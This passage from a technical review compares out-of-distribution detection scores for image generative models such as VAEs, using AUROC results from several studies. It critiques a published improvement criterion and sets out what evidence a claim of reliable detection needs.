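A new score with an AUROC of 0.95 would be a huge improvement over the likelihood in the first study and a tiny one in the last. Huang and colleagues used the same architecture as Xiao and colleagues, but the likelihood's AUROC differed. A result on this pair therefore means little without the likelihood's AUROC on the same trained model.

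The two values from Xiao and colleagues differ by 0.036. The researchers used 1,000 images per dataset for histograms and 5,000 for tables. If the ROC curve comes from the same 1,000 images as the histogram, its sampling error is about 0.009, compared with about 0.004 for the table. The difference is more than three times the combined error, so something besides the random choice of test images probably changed, perhaps the trained model. The values for likelihood regret on this pair also differ, at 0.999 for the curve and 0.988 in the table.

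Such differences are too small to affect the conclusion that likelihood fails on this pair, but large enough to change the ranking of the scores that work well. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, likelihood regret has 0.875 and the hierarchical ratio with BIVA has 0.891. The two figures come from different models, and neither has a published spread over training runs. Havtorn and colleagues reasonably describe the two methods as performing similarly.

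Training the same model several times helps to separate real differences from luck. Li and colleagues averaged five runs, and Chauhan and colleagues averaged six. Morningstar and colleagues compared five runs of the kernel density version of DoSE, which looks for unusual values of several statistics, with five runs of each competitor. Every DoSE run did better than every competing run. If DoSE and a competitor were equally good and their runs independent, the chance of this result would be 1 in 252, or 0.004 (Morningstar and colleagues give 0.003). This calculation covers only the randomness of training, and a different decoder or laboratory can change the result far more.

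### Matching likelihood where it already works

Li and colleagues argue that a new score should do at least as well as likelihood on every dataset pair. Likelihood is nearly perfect on SVHN against CIFAR-10, so a score that fails there discards information the model already provided. Someone who doesn't know which out-of-distribution inputs will arrive can't decide when to use the new score instead of likelihood.

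The study covers ten pairs: five on which likelihood does badly and five for "reverse verification." The table summarizes the AUROCs, and its last column shows the largest amount by which each score falls below likelihood on any pair.

| Score | Average | Lowest | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.532 | 0.077 | – |
| Hierarchical ratio | 0.669 | 0.401 | 0.369 |
| Adaptive ratio | 0.689 | 0.347 | 0.652 |
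| Background ratio | 0.717 | 0.246 | 0.020 |
| Post-hoc prior | 0.728 | 0.244 | 0 |
| WAIC, five VAEs | 0.733 | 0.455 | 0.088 |
| Likelihood regret | 0.757 | 0.349 | 0.068 |
| Entropy calibration | 0.792 | 0.341 | 0 |
| Input complexity (PNG) | 0.797 | 0.499 | 0.083 |
| Resultant | 0.879 | 0.712 | 0 |

Only the post-hoc prior, the entropy calibration and their combination, Resultant, match likelihood on all ten pairs. Li and colleagues designed all three to meet this requirement. Some of the comparison figures are uncertain because they differ from those in the original studies.

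Matching likelihood is not enough. The post-hoc prior meets the requirement everywhere, but on CIFAR-100 against SVHN it does so only because likelihood's AUROC is 0.077. Its own AUROC is 0.244, which is still a reversed ranking. Taken literally, the requirement is also too strict, because likelihood regret would fail it on MNIST against FashionMNIST, where its AUROC is 0.998 and likelihood's is 0.999. A usable version would let a score fall below likelihood by about as much as results vary between training runs, and would also set a minimum AUROC.

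The formal definition that Li and colleagues give has a more serious flaw. It compares differences between averages instead of AUROCs. With higher scores meaning "more likely OOD", the gap of a score is its average on foreign images minus its average on in-distribution images. The advantage of a new score S is

advantage(S) = gap(S) − gap(−log p)

and S counts as an improvement, or at least a match, when this is zero or more.

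Suppose the negative log-likelihood averages 500 nats higher on foreign images than on the others. Multiplying it by ten gives a gap of 5,000 and an advantage of 4,500, but doesn't change the ranking of the images, so the AUROC stays the same. A perfect detector that outputs 1 for every foreign image and 0 for every other image has a gap of 1 and an advantage of −499, so it fails the test.

Reversed pairs produce the opposite error. If likelihood has a gap of −500, dividing the score by ten shrinks the gap to −50 and gives an advantage of 450, even though the ranking is still backwards. A score that gives every image the same value has a gap of 0 and an advantage of 500.

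Averages can mislead even when two scores use the same unit. If three in-distribution images score 1, 2 and 3, and three foreign images score 4, 5 and 6, the gap between the averages is 3 and the AUROC is 1. If another score gives the in-distribution images the same values but the foreign images 0, 0 and 30, the gap rises to 8, but the AUROC falls to 0.33 because only one foreign image scores higher than any in-distribution image.

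Li and colleagues acknowledge that a larger gap only "usually" leads to better detection. They argue that combining the two corrections can't hurt, but their argument is about gaps, so it doesn't guarantee anything about AUROCs. The measured AUROCs on the ten pairs are much better evidence for Resultant than the derivation is.

### What a claim of reliability needs

A test of reliability should vary the model:

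- Several families, unless the claim is limited to one. The background ratio drops from 0.930 on PixelCNN to 0.265 on a VAE.
- Several decoder distributions. The effect of contrast on likelihood that Chauhan and colleagues found reverses between continuous Bernoulli and categorical decoders.
- Several capacities. With four times the channels, the AUROC of likelihood regret on CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.875 to 0.790, which Xiao and colleagues describe as a slight drop.
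- Several random seeds. Bouman and Heskes (2025) found low-error regions in autoencoders that appeared or disappeared depending on the seed.

It should also include foreign images with very different properties:

- Reverse pairs. The adaptive ratio scores 0.942 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.347 when the datasets are swapped.
- Noise. Input complexity with PNG scores 0.032 on it with a CIFAR-10 VAE.
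- Constant images. The background ratio scores 0.136 on them with an SVHN VAE.
- Subtle shifts. Likelihood regret reached only 0.582 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, according to the reviews of Xiao and colleagues' paper. One reviewer noted that methods based on classifiers, which need labelled training images, reach around 0.90.

Even plain likelihood should be tested on noise, because its performance can differ between VAEs. Xiao and colleagues measured a perfect AUROC on uniform noise with their CIFAR-10 VAE, but Li and colleagues report 0.718 on random images with theirs. Li and colleagues used a mixture of logistic distributions in the decoder and twice as many latent coordinates, and either difference could explain the lower score.

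Testing on subtle shifts also requires deciding what should count as out-of-distribution. Morningstar and colleagues report that, with a Glow trained on CelebA, the two versions of DoSE detected mirrored faces with AUROCs of 0.945 and 0.985. They count this as a success, but a mirrored portrait is still a plausible portrait, and most users would call the detection a false alarm. No score exceeded an AUROC of 0.533 on upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs, which a user might well want to detect. Corruptions such as blur and compression, which Bomatter and colleagues (2026) tried on flows, are often a better test, because a failing camera or a change in file format can produce them.

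A score's worst result should be reported alongside its average. Morningstar and colleagues ranked the scores on every dataset pair and averaged the ranks. Plain likelihood had an average rank of 2.2, better than the typicality test's 2.7. Yet on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.064, compared with 0.870 for the typicality test. Many of the pairs were easy for likelihood, and an average rank doesn't show how badly a score fails on the others.

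To show that a score is useful in practice, one also needs its false alarm rate at a threshold fixed in advance. The false positive rate at 80% detection isn't enough, because its threshold is chosen using the out-of-distribution images. The proper procedure is to set the threshold on one group of held-out in-distribution images, measure false alarms on another group, and report the detection rate for each out-of-distribution dataset. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the typicality test's false alarm rate on VAEs was higher than intended.

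The control experiments of Havtorn and colleagues show how far off a threshold set on training images could be. They write that training and test images had the same distribution of scores, within sampling error, but for SVHN the likelihood bound separated the two splits with an AUROC of 0.599. If the scores in both splits were Gaussian with equal spread, their means would differ by about 0.35 standard deviations. A threshold meant to give 5% false alarms would then give about 10% or about 2% on test images, depending on which split scores higher.

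A score that detects well can still be too slow to use. Likelihood regret takes just under 0.3 seconds per image, so scoring a million images one after another would take about 83 hours. Chauhan and colleagues describe their corrected likelihood as 50 to 100 times faster, which would reduce the time to between 50 and 100 minutes.

### Two published claims, rewritten

Xiao and colleagues write that likelihood regret is "effective on all the tasks" and has no failure case, but they report AUROCs of 0.691 on LSUN and 0.714 on CelebA. A reviewer objected that even the SVHN result, about 0.87, was not close to the optimum. The paper's tests were unusually broad for their time, covering noise, constant images, a VAE trained on SVHN, and different network sizes and KL weights. But the paper includes no other model families or decoder distributions, and it reports no false alarm rate at a threshold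 chosen without out-of-distribution data.

The evidence supports a narrower claim. On image VAEs with a categorical decoder, trained on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN, likelihood regret reached AUROCs of at least 0.87 on most out-of-distribution datasets, including noise and constant images, but only about 0.7 on faces and scenes and 0.58 on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues later found 0.349 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, so the claim can't extend to VAEs in general.

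Havtorn and colleagues claim that their hierarchical ratio "always allows correct OOD detection with high AUROC". With the ordinary hierarchical VAE, its AUROC was 0.939 or higher on 15 of 16 pairs of different datasets and 0.811 on the other, CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The pairs include both directions of the two classic tasks, as well as inverted images, which are a good check against success that depends only on brightness. But the researchers chose k with access to the out-of-distribution images, and they did not test the ratio on noise, constant images or corrupted photographs.

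When k was chosen for each foreign dataset, the ratio separated images with different content on 16 pairs, using hierarchical VAEs trained on four datasets. AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, but they could be lower with a fixed k. These results don't show that the ratio always separates such images.
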